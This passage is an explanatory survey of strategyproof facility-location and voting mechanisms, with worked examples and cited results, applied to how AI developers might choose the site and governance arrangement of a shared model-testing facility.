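A site at 3 leaves E 6 points away. Choosing the midpoint between the lowest and highest reports, (1 + 9)/2 = 5, would cut the greatest distance for any developer to 4, the lowest possible. This rule treats the worst-placed developer best, but it also lets that developer, E, gain by misreporting. If E reports 10, the site moves to 5.5, half a point closer to E's ideal.

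The standard measure of the loss from requiring truthful reporting is the approximation ratio, the worst-case cost under a rule divided by the lowest possible cost. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) derives the best achievable ratios for one site on a line. For social cost, the best ratio is 1, because the median is optimal. For maximum cost, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.

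A ratio of 2 is easy to achieve. If the extreme reports are a distance *L* apart, the best site is *L*/2 from the farthest developer, and any site between the extremes, including the median, is at most *L* from everyone. The median's ratio is 6/4 = 1.5 in the example, and it would be 2 if the reports were 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9.

To prove that no strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2, suppose that one does, and that it chooses a site at 6 when two developers report ideal points of 0 and 10. Now suppose the second developer's true ideal point is 6. The best site for 0 and 6 is 3, with a maximum cost of 3, so the rule must keep the maximum cost below 6, which means choosing a site strictly between 0 and 6. But the second developer can get the site at 6 by reporting 10, so the rule is not strategyproof. The same argument works for any other first choice, with the scale reversed if the site is below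 5, and adding developers between the two does not change the result.

### Choosing by lottery

Lotteries do better on this measure. Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose one that the survey by Chan and colleagues calls the left-right-middle mechanism. It picks the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. Its expected maximum cost is at most 3/2 times the optimum.

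In the example, the site would be at 1, 9 or 5 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the maximum costs would be 8, 8 and 4. The expected maximum cost is 8/4 + 8/4 + 4/2 = 6.

If E reports 10, the midpoint moves half a point closer to it. The midpoint is chosen half the time, so this reduces E's expected distance by 0.25. But the highest report, which is chosen a quarter of the time, now puts the site at 10 instead of 9, and this adds 0.25. E's expected distance therefore stays at 4. If E reports 8, every possible site except the one at 1 moves away from it.

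For these five developers, the lottery is worse than the median. Both have a maximum cost of 6, but for the lottery that is only an average, and its expected social cost is 17.5, compared with 13 for the median. The lottery helps only in lopsided cases such as 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9, where the median's maximum cost is 8 and the lottery's is still 6 on average. The lottery also has a one in four chance of choosing each extreme, and it is hard to imagine five companies and a government accepting that.

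Its protection against lying is also weaker than the median's, because the cancellation works only if a developer's loss rises in strict proportion to distance. If loss rose with the square of distance, making very bad outcomes disproportionately bad, E could reduce its expected loss from 24 to about 22.4 by exaggerating and reporting 10.

No other strategyproof lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3/2. Suppose two developers have ideal points at 4 and 6. Wherever the site lands, their distances from it add up to at least 2, so one of them, say the developer at 6, expects a distance of at least 1. Now suppose that this developer's ideal point is 8 instead. The best site is then 6, which is 2 away from each developer. But a strategyproof lottery must still place the site at least 1 away from 6 on average, or a developer whose true ideal point was 6 would gain by reporting 8. With two developers,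 each unit between the site and the midpoint adds one unit to the maximum distance. The expected maximum distance is therefore at least 3, which is 3/2 of the optimum. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that suitable charges would remove this problem by making truthful reporting the best strategy even when the site is the optimal midpoint.

### Two dimensions

A site's location on a map has two dimensions, and a governance arrangement may also have more than one, such as the degree of government control and the amount the site publishes. The natural extension is to take the median separately on each dimension. This rule is still strategyproof when dissatisfaction equals straight-line distance, but it no longer minimises total dissatisfaction.

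Suppose two developers are 4 units apart on an east-west line, and a third is 1 unit north of the point halfway between them. Taking the median on each axis puts the site at the halfway point, for a total distance of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The lowest possible total is about 4.47, with the site at the third developer's location. The median site's total is about 1.12 times that, which is the worst case for three developers. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, prove that for any odd number *n* the worst-case ratio is √2 · √(*n*² + 1)/(*n* + 1), and that no other deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a lower one. The ratio approaches √2, about 1.41, for large groups. For five developers it is about 1.20, so using the median rule to make truthful reporting the best strategy would add at most about a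 fifth to the lowest possible total distance.

The result depends on the direction of the axes, which someone also has to choose. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, instead rotates the axes at random before taking the medians, which lowers the worst-case ratio over groups of any size to 4/π, about 1.27. Nobody can gain by lying whichever rotation comes up, so this lottery, unlike the left-right-middle lottery, is not sensitive to how costs grow. The improvement matters mainly for large groups, because five developers already have a guarantee of 1.20 without a lottery.

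For the maximum cost on a map, the deterministic limit is again 2. How far a lottery can improve on that is still unknown, although several groups narrowed the range in the summer of 2026. In *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*, Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026) start with many participants divided equally among the corners of an equilateral triangle whose centre is 1 unit from each corner. Any lottery leaves at least one corner with an expected distance of 1 or more. They then spread that corner's participants around a circle centred on the corner and passing through the other two. The best site is now the circle's centre, where the maximum cost equals the radius, √3. But a strategyproof rule must place the site at least 1 unit from the circle's centre on average, since otherwise the participants at that corner could have gained by reporting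 the spread-out locations. The participant farthest from the site is then at least √3 + 1 away on average, so the ratio is at least 1 + 1/√3, about 1.58.

In *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026) raise this bound to about 1.605 for large groups. They also give a slightly better lottery than the previous best, with a guarantee that works out at about 1.77 for five developers. Gomes and colleagues show that no lottery can get below 1.277 with three or more participants, so the best ratio for five lies between 1.277 and about 1.77.

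With two developers, the best truthful rule puts each of them √2 times as far from the site as the midpoint would, at least among rules that do not depend on the map's scale or orientation. Nguyễn and colleagues achieve this with a lottery that treats the two reported locations as opposite corners of a square and picks one of the other two corners at random. If the developers are 1,000 kilometres apart, each is about 707 kilometres from the site, compared with 500 at the midpoint. Exaggerating does not help a developer, because reporting a location further from the other developer also pushes the site further off to the side.

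| One site | Cost measured | Best guarantee without a lottery | Best known with a lottery | Proven limit for lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a line | Social | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On a line | Maximum | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| On a map | Social | about 1.41 | about 1.27 | No general limit known |
| On a map | Maximum | 2 | Just under 2 for large groups | about 1.605 |

Worst-case guarantees weaken when a vote covers more dimensions. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, prove that no strategyproof lottery can keep its result within a factor of the optimum that is below 2 by a fixed margin for every group size and every number of dimensions. This is discouraging for developers who hope to settle place, control, publication and fees in one vote, though it concerns worst cases with very large groups. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems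 under Lₚ-norm Social Cost* (2026) shows that, on a map, choosing the median on each axis stays within a factor of 2 of the optimum for a broad family of fairness measures, including total and maximum distance.

The larger risk with several axes is that a developer's preference on one may depend on the outcome on another. Suppose a developer would welcome a government host if the site published nothing, but would want an industry body if it published everything. Its best report on control then depends on the result of the vote on publication, so voting axis by axis is no longer strategyproof.

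### A shortlist of cities

Organisers might prefer to list cities and let the developers rank them. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that when voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only deterministic strategyproof rule is dictatorship, in which one voter's first choice always wins.

Take five developers with these rankings of three cities.

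| Developer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | San Francisco | Washington | London |
| C | Washington | San Francisco | London |
| D and E | London | Washington | San Francisco |

In a plurality vote, each developer names one city and the city with the most votes wins. Honest votes give San Francisco two, London two and Washington one. If ties go to the city that comes first in the alphabet, London, C's last choice, wins. C can vote for San Francisco instead, so that it wins three votes to two. Run-offs and points systems could remove this opportunity or replace it with another, but by the theorem each of them has some set of rankings at which a voter gains by lying.

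A majority vote is strategyproof if only two cities are on the list, but developers would then compete over who writes the list. Organisers could also draw one developer at random and use its first choice, which is called random dictatorship. A developer's report matters only if that developer is drawn, so it has no reason to name anything but its true favourite. Chan and colleagues report that, on any network of possible locations, this method's expected social cost is at most 2 − 2/*n* times the lowest possible for *n* developers, or 1.6 times for five. On the governance scale, A to E would face an expected social cost of 16.8, compared with the median's 13.

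The remaining way to make truthful reporting the best strategy is to restrict the rankings. The table's rankings are all single-peaked if the cities are in the order San Francisco, Washington, London, since nobody puts Washington last. Choosing the median of the first choices selects Washington, and C no longer has any reason to lie. Washington came last in the plurality vote, but it would beat either of the other cities head-to-head by three votes to two.

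Truthful reporting can stop being the best strategy if even one developer has an unusual ranking. Suppose D is on bad terms with the White House and ranks London first and Washington last. If D honestly names London, the median is still Washington. If D names San Francisco instead, the median moves there, which D prefers to Washington.

### Are developers' preferences single-peaked?

No published survey of AI developers seems to settle whether their preferences are single-peaked, but one would not be hard to run. With five positions in a fixed order, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked, so finding that every developer's ranking was one of the 16 would be strong evidence for the assumption. The survey would have to be separate from the choice of site, or developers would have a reason to distort their answers.

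Single-peaked preferences are plausible when one trade-off dominates. For example, more government control might make a site's findings more credible but expose a developer to more legal orders. If each extra step towards government adds less credibility and more exposure than the last, the developer's preferences have a single peak. Mild rivalry also leaves preferences single-peaked. Suppose a developer's loss is the site's distance from its own ideal point minus half the site's distance from a rival's. Its preferences still peak only at its own ideal point, because moving the site away from there always loses it more than it gains from the rival's greater distance. Single-peakedness can fail if the developer gives its rivals' distances more weight than its own.

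The conduct of the three companies behind the planned standards body suggests that their preferences were not single-peaked. According to Stan's account, they first sought federal oversight and turned to a body of their own when that failed. If their preferences had a single peak near the government end, their second choice should have been a half-public hybrid, not an industry body. Perhaps they disliked hybrids, or perhaps none was available.

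The scale may also be too crude. "Government" at 10 could mean Washington, London or a treaty body, and a developer might favor one and fear another. Two developers who both report 9 could then want different things, and one developer's peak could depend on which government it had in mind.

The plain median can remain strategyproof even when some developers' preferences are not single-peaked. Saporiti (2006), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, shows that this holds when the developers can be ordered from least to most favourable to government. For any two positions, if one developer prefers the more governmental one, so must every developer further along the order. A developer that ranks an industry body first, a government agency second and a hybrid last does not have single-peaked preferences, but it can fit into such an order. However, the phantoms must be at the ends of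 the scale, which rules out a public default at 5.

Narrower questions would probably fit the theory better than a scale from industry to government. Developers could vote on the number of board seats for public appointees, or on the number of days a developer gets to review a report before publication. A company is unlikely to like review periods of 10 and 60 days but dislike one of 30. A median vote on each question would then be fairly safe from strategic misreporting, provided that the answer to one did not change what developers wanted on the other. Truthful voting still would not guarantee that every developer took part. Even E's best report leaves the site 6 points from where E wants it, and the median rule does not stop E from walking away.

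## When rivals want the site far away or more than one site is built

The median rule makes truthful reporting safe only if every developer wants the site close to its ideal point. Some developers might want the site far away instead, because a building that held several companies' model weights could attract thieves and protesters to its neighbourhood. On the governance scale, a developer might most dislike one arrangement, such as a hybrid at 5, and prefer arrangements further from it. These motives are plausible but not documented.

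A developer may also want the site far from a rival, because a nearby site would save the rival travel time and give it first pick of the staff. Preferences stay single-peaked if this rivalry is mild, but not if it is strong. Suppose a developer with an ideal point of 3 has a rival at 7, and the developer's loss is its own distance from the site minus twice the rival's. Its loss is 4 if the site is at 7, 1 at 10, −8 at 3 and −11 at 0, so it most wants to avoid the rival's ideal point. The closest developed theory seems to be the one for facilities that people don't want near them, such as waste plants.

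### A vote between the two ends

Suppose the scale from 0 to 10 is a road between two cities, and each developer has an office on the road and wants the site as far away as possible. The total distance from the offices is always largest at one end of the road, so the organisers could calculate the total for each end and choose the larger. But a developer can gain by lying about where its office is. With offices at 3 and 8, the total is 11 for a site at 0 and 9 for a site at 10, so the site goes to 0. If the first developer claims that its office is at 1, the totals become 9 and 11, and the site moves to 10. That is 7 away from the developer's real office instead of 3.

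Feigenbaum and Sethuraman (2014), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for One-Dimensional Hybrid and Obnoxious Facility Location Models*, analyse a majority vote between the two ends of a line. Each developer's vote goes to the end farther from its reported office. Only two outcomes are possible, so lying can only move a developer's vote to the end it likes less.

The vote doesn't account for how strongly each developer prefers one end. Suppose three developers have offices at 4.9 and two at 10. The three slightly prefer a site at 10, which is 5.1 away, to one at 0, which is 4.9 away, and they outvote the other two. The total distance is then 3 × 5.1 = 15.3, whereas a site at 0 would have given 3 × 4.9 + 2 × 10 = 34.7, about 2.3 times as much. In larger groups, with a bare majority just short of the midpoint and everyone else at 10, the ratio approaches 3. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman prove that no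 deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 3.

They also prove that no such rule gives any guarantee for the worst-placed developer. In the example, the site ends up right next to the two developers at 10, although a site at 0 would have been at least 4.9 away from every developer.

Lotteries improve the guarantee for the total. Tossing a coin between the ends has a ratio of 2. Choosing the majority's end with probability 12/23, the other end with probability 8/23 and the midpoint with probability 3/23 lowers the ratio to 23/13, about 1.77. These are worst-case figures, and in the example the coin toss does better, with an expected total of 25 against about 21.4 for the second lottery. *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2025) extends the analysis to a wide range of fairness measures. Its bounds are exact for deterministic rules, but some gaps remain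 for lotteries.

The organisers could also ask each developer directly which end it prefers. Voting honestly is then the best strategy whatever a developer's motive, even strong rivalry. However, a developer that doesn't know what its rival wants may not know which end to choose.

### When some want the site near and others want it far

Feigenbaum and Sethuraman's rule also works when some developers want the site near and others want it far away, even if a developer can lie about both its office location and its preference. The rule again counts each developer as a vote for the end it prefers. A developer that wants the site far away gets a benefit equal to its distance from the site, and one that wants it near gets 10 minus that distance. The worst-case ratio for total benefit is still 3.

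Suppose developers A to E have offices at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 respectively, and that A, B and E want the site near while C and D want it far. A, B and D vote for 0 and C and E vote for 10, so the site goes to 0, with a total benefit of 28. The best position, at 1, would give 29. If all five want the site near, the vote still picks 0, with a social cost of 22 instead of the median's 13. Organisers should therefore keep the median rule unless they have some reason to expect that developers want the site far away.

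For a physical site, the organisers usually know where the developers' offices are. Chan and colleagues report that when locations are known and only the preference for near or far is private, a strategyproof rule can always achieve the largest total benefit. This result does not help with governance, because a developer's position on the governance scale is private.

### Two sites at the extremes

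If the organisers build two sites, each developer can use the nearer one. The simplest rule that gives developers no reason to lie about their preferred location puts the sites at the lowest and highest reported positions. The two outermost developers get exactly what they want. A developer in between can move a site only by reporting a position beyond one of the extremes, which pushes that site further away from them.

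In the running example, the sites go to 1 and 9, and the distances are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0, for a social cost of 5. The optimum is 4, with sites at 2 and 7, for example. The rule does worse when most developers cluster near one extreme but not at it. If one developer reports 0, three report 1 and one reports 10, the social cost is 3, while sites at 1 and 10 would reduce it to 1. For *n* developers, the worst-case ratio to the optimum is *n* − 2. Fotakis and Tzamos prove, in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (2012), that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better on a line. They also prove that this is the only anonymous one whose ratio is bounded for a given number of participants. Chan and colleagues add that with three sites and four participants, no anonymous, deterministic and strategyproof rule has a bounded ratio.

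A lottery called the proportional mechanism, which dates from 2010, keeps the ratio at 4 for groups of any size. It draws one developer at random, with equal probability for each, and puts a site at that developer's reported position. It then draws a second developer, with probability proportional to its distance from the first, and puts the other site at the second developer's reported position.

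Ma and Peng (2026), in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, lower this to 11/3, about 3.67. They introduce a second lottery, which draws a pair of participants with probability proportional to the distance between them. Its ratio is also 4, but in different cases. They define a dispersion *h* between 0 and 1, which is low when participants cluster tightly around the two best sites. The older lottery's ratio is at most 4 − *h*/2 and the new one's is at most 3 + *h*. Using the older lottery with probability 2/3 and the new one with probability 1/3 gives

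(2/3)(4 − *h*/2) + (1/3)(3 + *h*) = 11/3,

so the dispersion cancels out. The combination is strategyproof on a line and on a map. Ma and Peng also prove that no strategyproof lottery can have a ratio below about 1.207, which leaves a wide gap.

None of this improves on the simple rule when there are only a few developers. With five, placing the sites at the extremes guarantees a ratio of 3, and the lotteries' general guarantees are better only with six or more. For developers A to E, the proportional mechanism has an expected social cost of about 5.8, compared with 5 for sites at the extremes.

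Organisers can also discourage lying by controlling who uses which site. Chan and colleagues describe rules that require each participant to use the facility nearest its reported location, so a developer that lied might have to travel to a site it didn't want. With this requirement, a version of the proportional mechanism is strategyproof on a line for any number of sites *k*, with a ratio of 4*k*.

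The social cost also makes a second site look better than it may be. With sites at 1 and 9 on the governance scale, one body would be close to industry and the other close to government, and each developer would use the one it preferred. Developers would be less dissatisfied, but outsiders would be much less able to compare rivals under the same tests.

### Adding to an existing site or choosing from a list

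A shared AI testing site would probably not be the first, because government institutes already test several developers' models. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (Qin, Fang and Liu, 2026) studies where to put a new facility when one already exists and participants can use either.

Suppose one developer is 300 kilometres west of the existing site and another is 400 kilometres east of it. Building the new site at the eastern developer's office minimises the longest distance from either developer to its nearest site, at 300 kilometres. But if the western developer claims to be 500 kilometres west, the new site goes there, only 200 kilometres from that developer's real office. Qin and colleagues prevent this by building on the farther developer's side, at that developer's distance from the existing site or twice the nearer developer's, whichever is greater.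 If both report honestly, the new site goes 600 kilometres east, deliberately past the eastern developer's office, and the longest distance is still 300 kilometres. If the western developer makes the same false claim, the new site goes 800 kilometres west, farther from that developer's real office than the existing site is.

When every developer is on the same side of the existing site, the rule places the new site at the farthest reported location. Its maximum cost is at most twice the optimum, the best guarantee possible for a deterministic strategyproof rule, and it achieves at least two-thirds of the best possible improvement over having only the old site. For social cost, the best deterministic ratio is between 1.5 and *n*. The model treats the two sites as interchangeable, which would not hold if a developer trusted only one of the hosts.

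A fixed list of places causes a different loss. As with a gap in the governance scale, choosing the permitted place nearest the median is strategyproof, as *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) shows, but no longer minimises social cost. Suppose again that three developers are at 4.9 and two are at 10, but now all of them want the site near and only 0 and 10 are available. The median is 4.9, so the site goes to 0, at a social cost of 34.7 instead of the 15.3 it would be at 10. Chan and colleagues report that the worst-case ratio is 3 without a lottery and 2 with the best lottery.

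The organisers might also want two different facilities, such as a secure cluster for running models and an office for auditing records, and some developers might need only one of them. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) assumes that the organisers know who needs which facility and that the two facilities cannot share a place. The two groups can then compete for the same place, and the best deterministic ratio on a line rises to 7. The paper also corrects an earlier claim that a ratio of 3 was possible when each participant needs only one facility, because the rule behind that claim turned out to be manipulable. Organisers should probably have somebody try to manipulate a new rule before they rely on it.

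| Total distance on a line | Best ratio without a lottery | Best ratio with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites anywhere | *n* − 2 | Between about 1.21 and 3.67 |
| One new site beside an existing one | Between 1.5 and *n* | Between about 1.04 and 6 |
| One site from a fixed list | 3 | 2 |
| Two different facilities from a fixed list | 7 | Between 2.5 and 3 |

If the money covers only one type of facility, developers have another reason to lie about their locations. One that is far from the only available site can claim to be next to it to get the type it wants. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2025), in *Truthful Facility Location with Candidate Locations and Limited Resources*, prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best total benefit in this case. When locations are known, as office addresses are, they achieve an approximation ratio of about 2.325.

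### Coalitions, affiliates and false names

The median rule also resists coalitions, because no group of developers can misreport together and all end up better off. D and E want the site above 3, but they already report numbers above 3, so they can move it up only if A, B or C also reports a number above 3, and any of those three would lose by doing so.

This protection does not cover side payments. If C reports 7, the median rises to 7. C's distance increases by 4, but D's and E's each fall by 4, so D and E could jointly compensate C and still be better off. The organisers would have to ban such deals and find a way to detect them.

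A developer with spare legal entities can manipulate the result without a partner. Like E with its subsidiaries, D could raise the median from 3 to 7 by entering two affiliates. If the organisers cannot trace every report to its owner, they can use a false-name-proof rule, under which no participant gains by submitting extra reports. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) observes that voting theory has given this problem less attention because most elections have an authority that can enforce one person, one vote. A private consortium of AI developers might have no such authority.

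According to Chan and colleagues, choosing the lowest reported location for one site on a line has the best worst-case ratio of any false-name-proof rule, for both social and maximum cost. Extra reports either change nothing or move the site lower, away from everyone. But the rule always lets the developer closest to the industry end decide. In the running example, the site goes to 1, with a social cost of 17. With one developer at 0 and four at 10, the social cost would be four times the optimum.

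The public default described earlier, which keeps the site at 5 unless every report is on the same side, avoids this bias. Extra ballots can only widen the range of reports, which never brings the site closer to the developer that sent them. But the number of phantoms must always be one less than the number of reports. If it were fixed at four, D could still move the site to 7 by entering six affiliates.

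With two sites, placing them at the extreme reports is also the best deterministic false-name-proof rule on a line.

### Choosing through blocs

Developers might choose a site through blocs, perhaps one per country, that each submit one proposal. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2020), in *Approximate mechanism design for distributed facility location*, study a rule in which each bloc proposes the median of its members' reported locations and the site goes to the median of the proposals. The rule is strategyproof, but the outcome depends on how developers are grouped into blocs.

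Suppose there are three blocs of three developers. In two blocs, two members want the site at 0 and one wants it at 10, while all three members of the third bloc want 10. The blocs propose 0, 0 and 10, so the site goes to 0 although five of the nine developers want 10. In larger groups, just over a quarter of the developers can prevail if they form bare majorities in a bare majority of the blocs. The worst-case ratio is therefore 3, which is the best possible for a strategyproof rule with blocs of equal size. It rises to 7 when the organisers must choose from a fixed list of places. Developers would have a strong reason to argue about how the blocs are drawn, even though they would have no reason to lie about where they want the site.

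Deligkas, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026), in *Distributed Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location*, study rules under which each bloc nominates one member's location and two facilities are then built at nominated locations. Every participant cares about its distance to both facilities, as a developer would if it had to use both. If each participant wants to minimise the sum of the two distances, the best strategyproof ratio is 1 + √2, about 2.41. Dropping the strategyproofness requirement does not improve this ratio, so the entire loss comes from using blocs. If each participant wants to minimise its distance to the farther facility, the best ratio is 4.5 with strategyproofness and 4 without it.

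### Starting from a prediction

Organisers may be able to predict the best site fairly well before anyone reports. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022) build such a prediction into the rule in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*. On a line, the site goes to the predicted point if that point lies within the range of the reports, and otherwise to the nearest report. This is the public default rule with the prediction in place of 5, so it is strategyproof. If the prediction is the point that minimises the maximum cost, the rule chooses it. If the prediction is wrong, the maximum cost is still at most twice the optimum, which is the same guarantee as the median's.

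For A to E, the correct prediction is 5, which gives a maximum cost of 4. A prediction of 8 raises the maximum cost to 7, and a prediction of 10 puts the site at 9 and raises it to 8. A bad prediction can also increase the social cost, which is 23 with the site at 9, compared with 13 at the median.

On a map, applying the rule separately to each axis is still optimal when the prediction is right, but a wrong prediction can do more harm, as the worst-case ratio rises from 2 to 1 + √2. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule that improves on 2 when the prediction is right has a worst-case ratio of at least 1 + √2. Small errors do little harm. If the prediction misses by a tenth of the distance from the optimal site to the farthest developer, the result is at most 10 per cent worse than the optimum.

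For total distance on a map, the organisers can choose how much to trust the prediction by adding more or fewer phantoms at the predicted point. With five developers and two phantoms, the ratio is at most about 1.09 if the prediction is right and 2.54 if it is wrong. The general guarantee without a prediction is about 1.41, so adding the phantoms makes sense only if the organisers are fairly confident in the prediction. *Mechanism Design With Predictions for Obnoxious Facility Location* (2022) applies the same approach to unwanted facilities.

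These guarantees assume that the organisers fix the prediction before the vote and that no developer can influence it. For a testing site, the organisers would probably have to base the prediction on past contracts and public statements, which are weak evidence of what developers want. A developer that expected this could shape its contracts and statements to move the prediction, so it would again have an incentive to misreport what it wants, this time before the vote.

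## Choosing a site by bids and compensation

The voting rules take into account where developers want the site but not how much the location matters to them. If developers can pay and receive money, they can show how strong their preferences are, and the rule can make exaggeration costly.

Suppose three new developers, F, G and H, must choose among three sites. The table shows what each site is worth to each developer, in millions of dollars, compared with having no shared site.

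| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| H | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | 13 |

In this setting, a rule is efficient if it picks the site with the highest total value, which here is site 2 with 15.

Suppose the organisers ask for these values and pick the site with the highest total. If H reports 11 for site 3 instead of its true value of 8, that site's total rises to 16 and it wins, so H gets a site worth 8 to it instead of 5. F can respond by reporting 15 for site 1, which raises that site's total to 17. Exaggeration carries no penalty, so nothing limits the values they report.

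Charging each developer whatever it reports for the winning site gives it a reason to understate instead of overstate. If F is honest, it pays 4 for a site worth 4 and gains nothing. *Menu Auctions and Resource Allocation* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) shows that auctions of this kind can have inefficient results. In the example, suppose F offers 10 for site 1, G and H offer 4.5 and 5.5 for site 3, nobody offers anything for site 2, and ties go to site 3. Site 3 wins, although site 2 is worth 2 more in total. No developer can profitably correct this alone, because it would have to offer more than 10 for site 2. Bernheim and Whinston recover efficiency by considering only equilibria in which offers correctly reflect relative preferences. That excludes this case, but real bidders might still end up in it.

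### Pivotal payments

The solution is to make a developer's payment independent of the number it reports, as long as the decision stays the same. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed this for auctions. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In the 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to public decisions, and economists call the resulting family of rules Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms. In the version used here, the site with the highest reported total wins, and each developer makes a pivotal payment equal to the loss its report imposes on the others by changing the decision.

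Without F's report, the totals for G and H at sites 1, 2 and 3 would be 2, 11 and 13, and site 3 would win. F's report moves the choice to site 2, where G and H get 11 instead of 13, so F pays 2. Without G's report, the totals for F and H would be 12, 9 and 8, and site 1 would win. G's report moves the choice to site 2, where F and H get 9 instead of 12, so G pays 3. Without H's report, the totals for F and G would be 10, 10 and 5. Site 2 is already tied for best, so H pays nothing.

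The next table shows whether any developer could do better by lying. It lists what each would gain, after its payment, if it used its report to bring about each site while the other reports stayed the same.

| | Net gain at site 1 | Net gain at site 2 | Net gain at site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 2 | 5 | 3 |

F can force the choice of site 1 by exaggerating, but it would then pay 11 for a site worth 10 to it. In general, if site *k* wins, developer *i*'s net gain is

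*vᵢ*(*k*) + (the others' reported total at *k*) − (the others' highest reported total at any site).

The last term does not depend on developer *i*'s report, so the developer wants the site that maximises the first two terms. The rule picks that site if the developer reports its true values, even if the other developers are lying.

The organisers now have 5 million, and they cannot return it in equal shares, because H could then gain by reporting 4, 5 and 9 instead of 2, 5 and 8. Site 2 would still win, by 15 to 14 and 14, and H would still pay nothing, but F's payment would rise from 2 to 3 and G's from 3 to 5. The organisers would collect 8 instead of 5, and H's share would rise from 1.67 to 2.67. Spending the money on the site's running costs has the same flaw if the developers would otherwise pay those costs. The money has to go to somebody whose gain the developers do not share.

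Pivotal payments also do little to stop collusion. Suppose F and G each add 10 to their reported value for site 2. The totals become 12, 35 and 13, and site 2 now wins even if either F's or G's report is left out, so neither developer pays. Each exaggeration cancels the other developer's charge, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

That agreement costs the organisers 5 million but doesn't move the facility from the right site. G and H can do more harm by each adding 10 to its value for site 3, which then wins with 33 and nobody pays. G gets 5 instead of the net gain of 3 it would get by bidding honestly, H gets 8 instead of 5, and F gets nothing. The median rule is much safer against collusion because coalitions can exploit it only through side payments.

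### Bids that sum to zero

*Choosing Wisely* (Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2002) proposes a rule that returns all the money to the developers. Each developer submits a positive or negative bid for every site, and its bids must sum to zero. The site with the highest total bid wins. That total cannot be negative, because the totals for all sites sum to zero. Each developer pays its bid for the winning site, or receives money if the bid is negative, and the organisers divide the net amount equally among the developers.

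A cautious developer can bid its value for each site minus its average value over all the sites. F's average is 14/3, or about 4.67, so it bids 10 − 4.67 = 5.33 for site 1.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's bids | 5.33 | −0.67 | −4.67 |
| G's bids | −3.67 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| H's bids | −3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | −1.33 | 1.67 | −0.33 |

Site 2 wins. G pays 2.33, F receives 0.67, and the remaining 1.67 is split equally, so each developer gets 0.56. After the split, G pays a net 1.78, F receives 1.22 and H receives 0.56. Counting the value of the site, F ends up with 5.22, G with 4.22 and H with 5.56.

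These bids are cautious because they guarantee the developer at least its average value. Whichever site wins, the developer ends up with that value plus a share of a total that cannot be negative. *In whose backyard?* (Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2006) presents such lower bounds as one of the rule's attractions.

Truthful bidding is not always a developer's best reply to the other bids, however. G could lower its bid for site 2 by 1.5 and raise its bids for sites 1 and 3 by 1.2 and 0.3. Site 2 would still win narrowly, and G would be 1 million better off. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein prove that every equilibrium, meaning every set of bids in which no developer can gain by changing only its own, selects an efficient site. Their proof assumes that the participants know one another's values and only the organiser does not.

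Even then, the developers may find it hard to predict what they will pay, because almost any division of the gains above the guaranteed minimums can be an equilibrium (Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou, 2011, *Smooth Multibidding Mechanisms*). In the example, the minimums are 4.67, 3.67 and 5, which leaves 1.67 to divide. Equilibrium also depends on a tie-break in which each participant nominates one option and the nominated options have priority.

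Their own version replaces the tie-break with a lottery. Each site gets a small fixed weight *ε*, plus its total bid if that is positive. Its chance of winning is its share of the combined weight of all sites. The equilibrium outcome is then unique, and the participants share the gains equally. As *ε* shrinks, the chance of an inefficient choice approaches zero, and the payoffs in the example approach 5.22, 4.22 and 5.56, the same as with cautious bids. The drawback is a small chance that the lottery picks a site that nobody's bids supported.

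Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou suggest using the rule for large European research facilities. They note that the official forum that listed 35 planned projects in 2006 did not say how countries should choose the hosts. A country's positive bid for a place would be the extra contribution it offers if the facility goes there, and a negative bid would be the compensation it wants. Developers could bid in the same way on the location of a shared testing site. Governments have already made such bargains without a formal rule, as when Japan accepted concessions for letting France host the ITER fusion reactor.

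Developers know much less about one another than the original proof requires. *Multibidding Game under Uncertainty* (Veszteg 2004) analyses the rule when participants have private values and choose between two projects. Participants bid less than the true difference between their values for the two projects. If that difference is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on zero, each of two participants bids a third of it, while the cautious bid would be half. Both reduce their bids by the same proportion, so the better project still wins. With more participants, the proportions vary slightly and the rule can choose the worse project, but in Veszteg's simulations it chose correctly 98.6 per cent of the time with three participants and 99.1 per cent with five.

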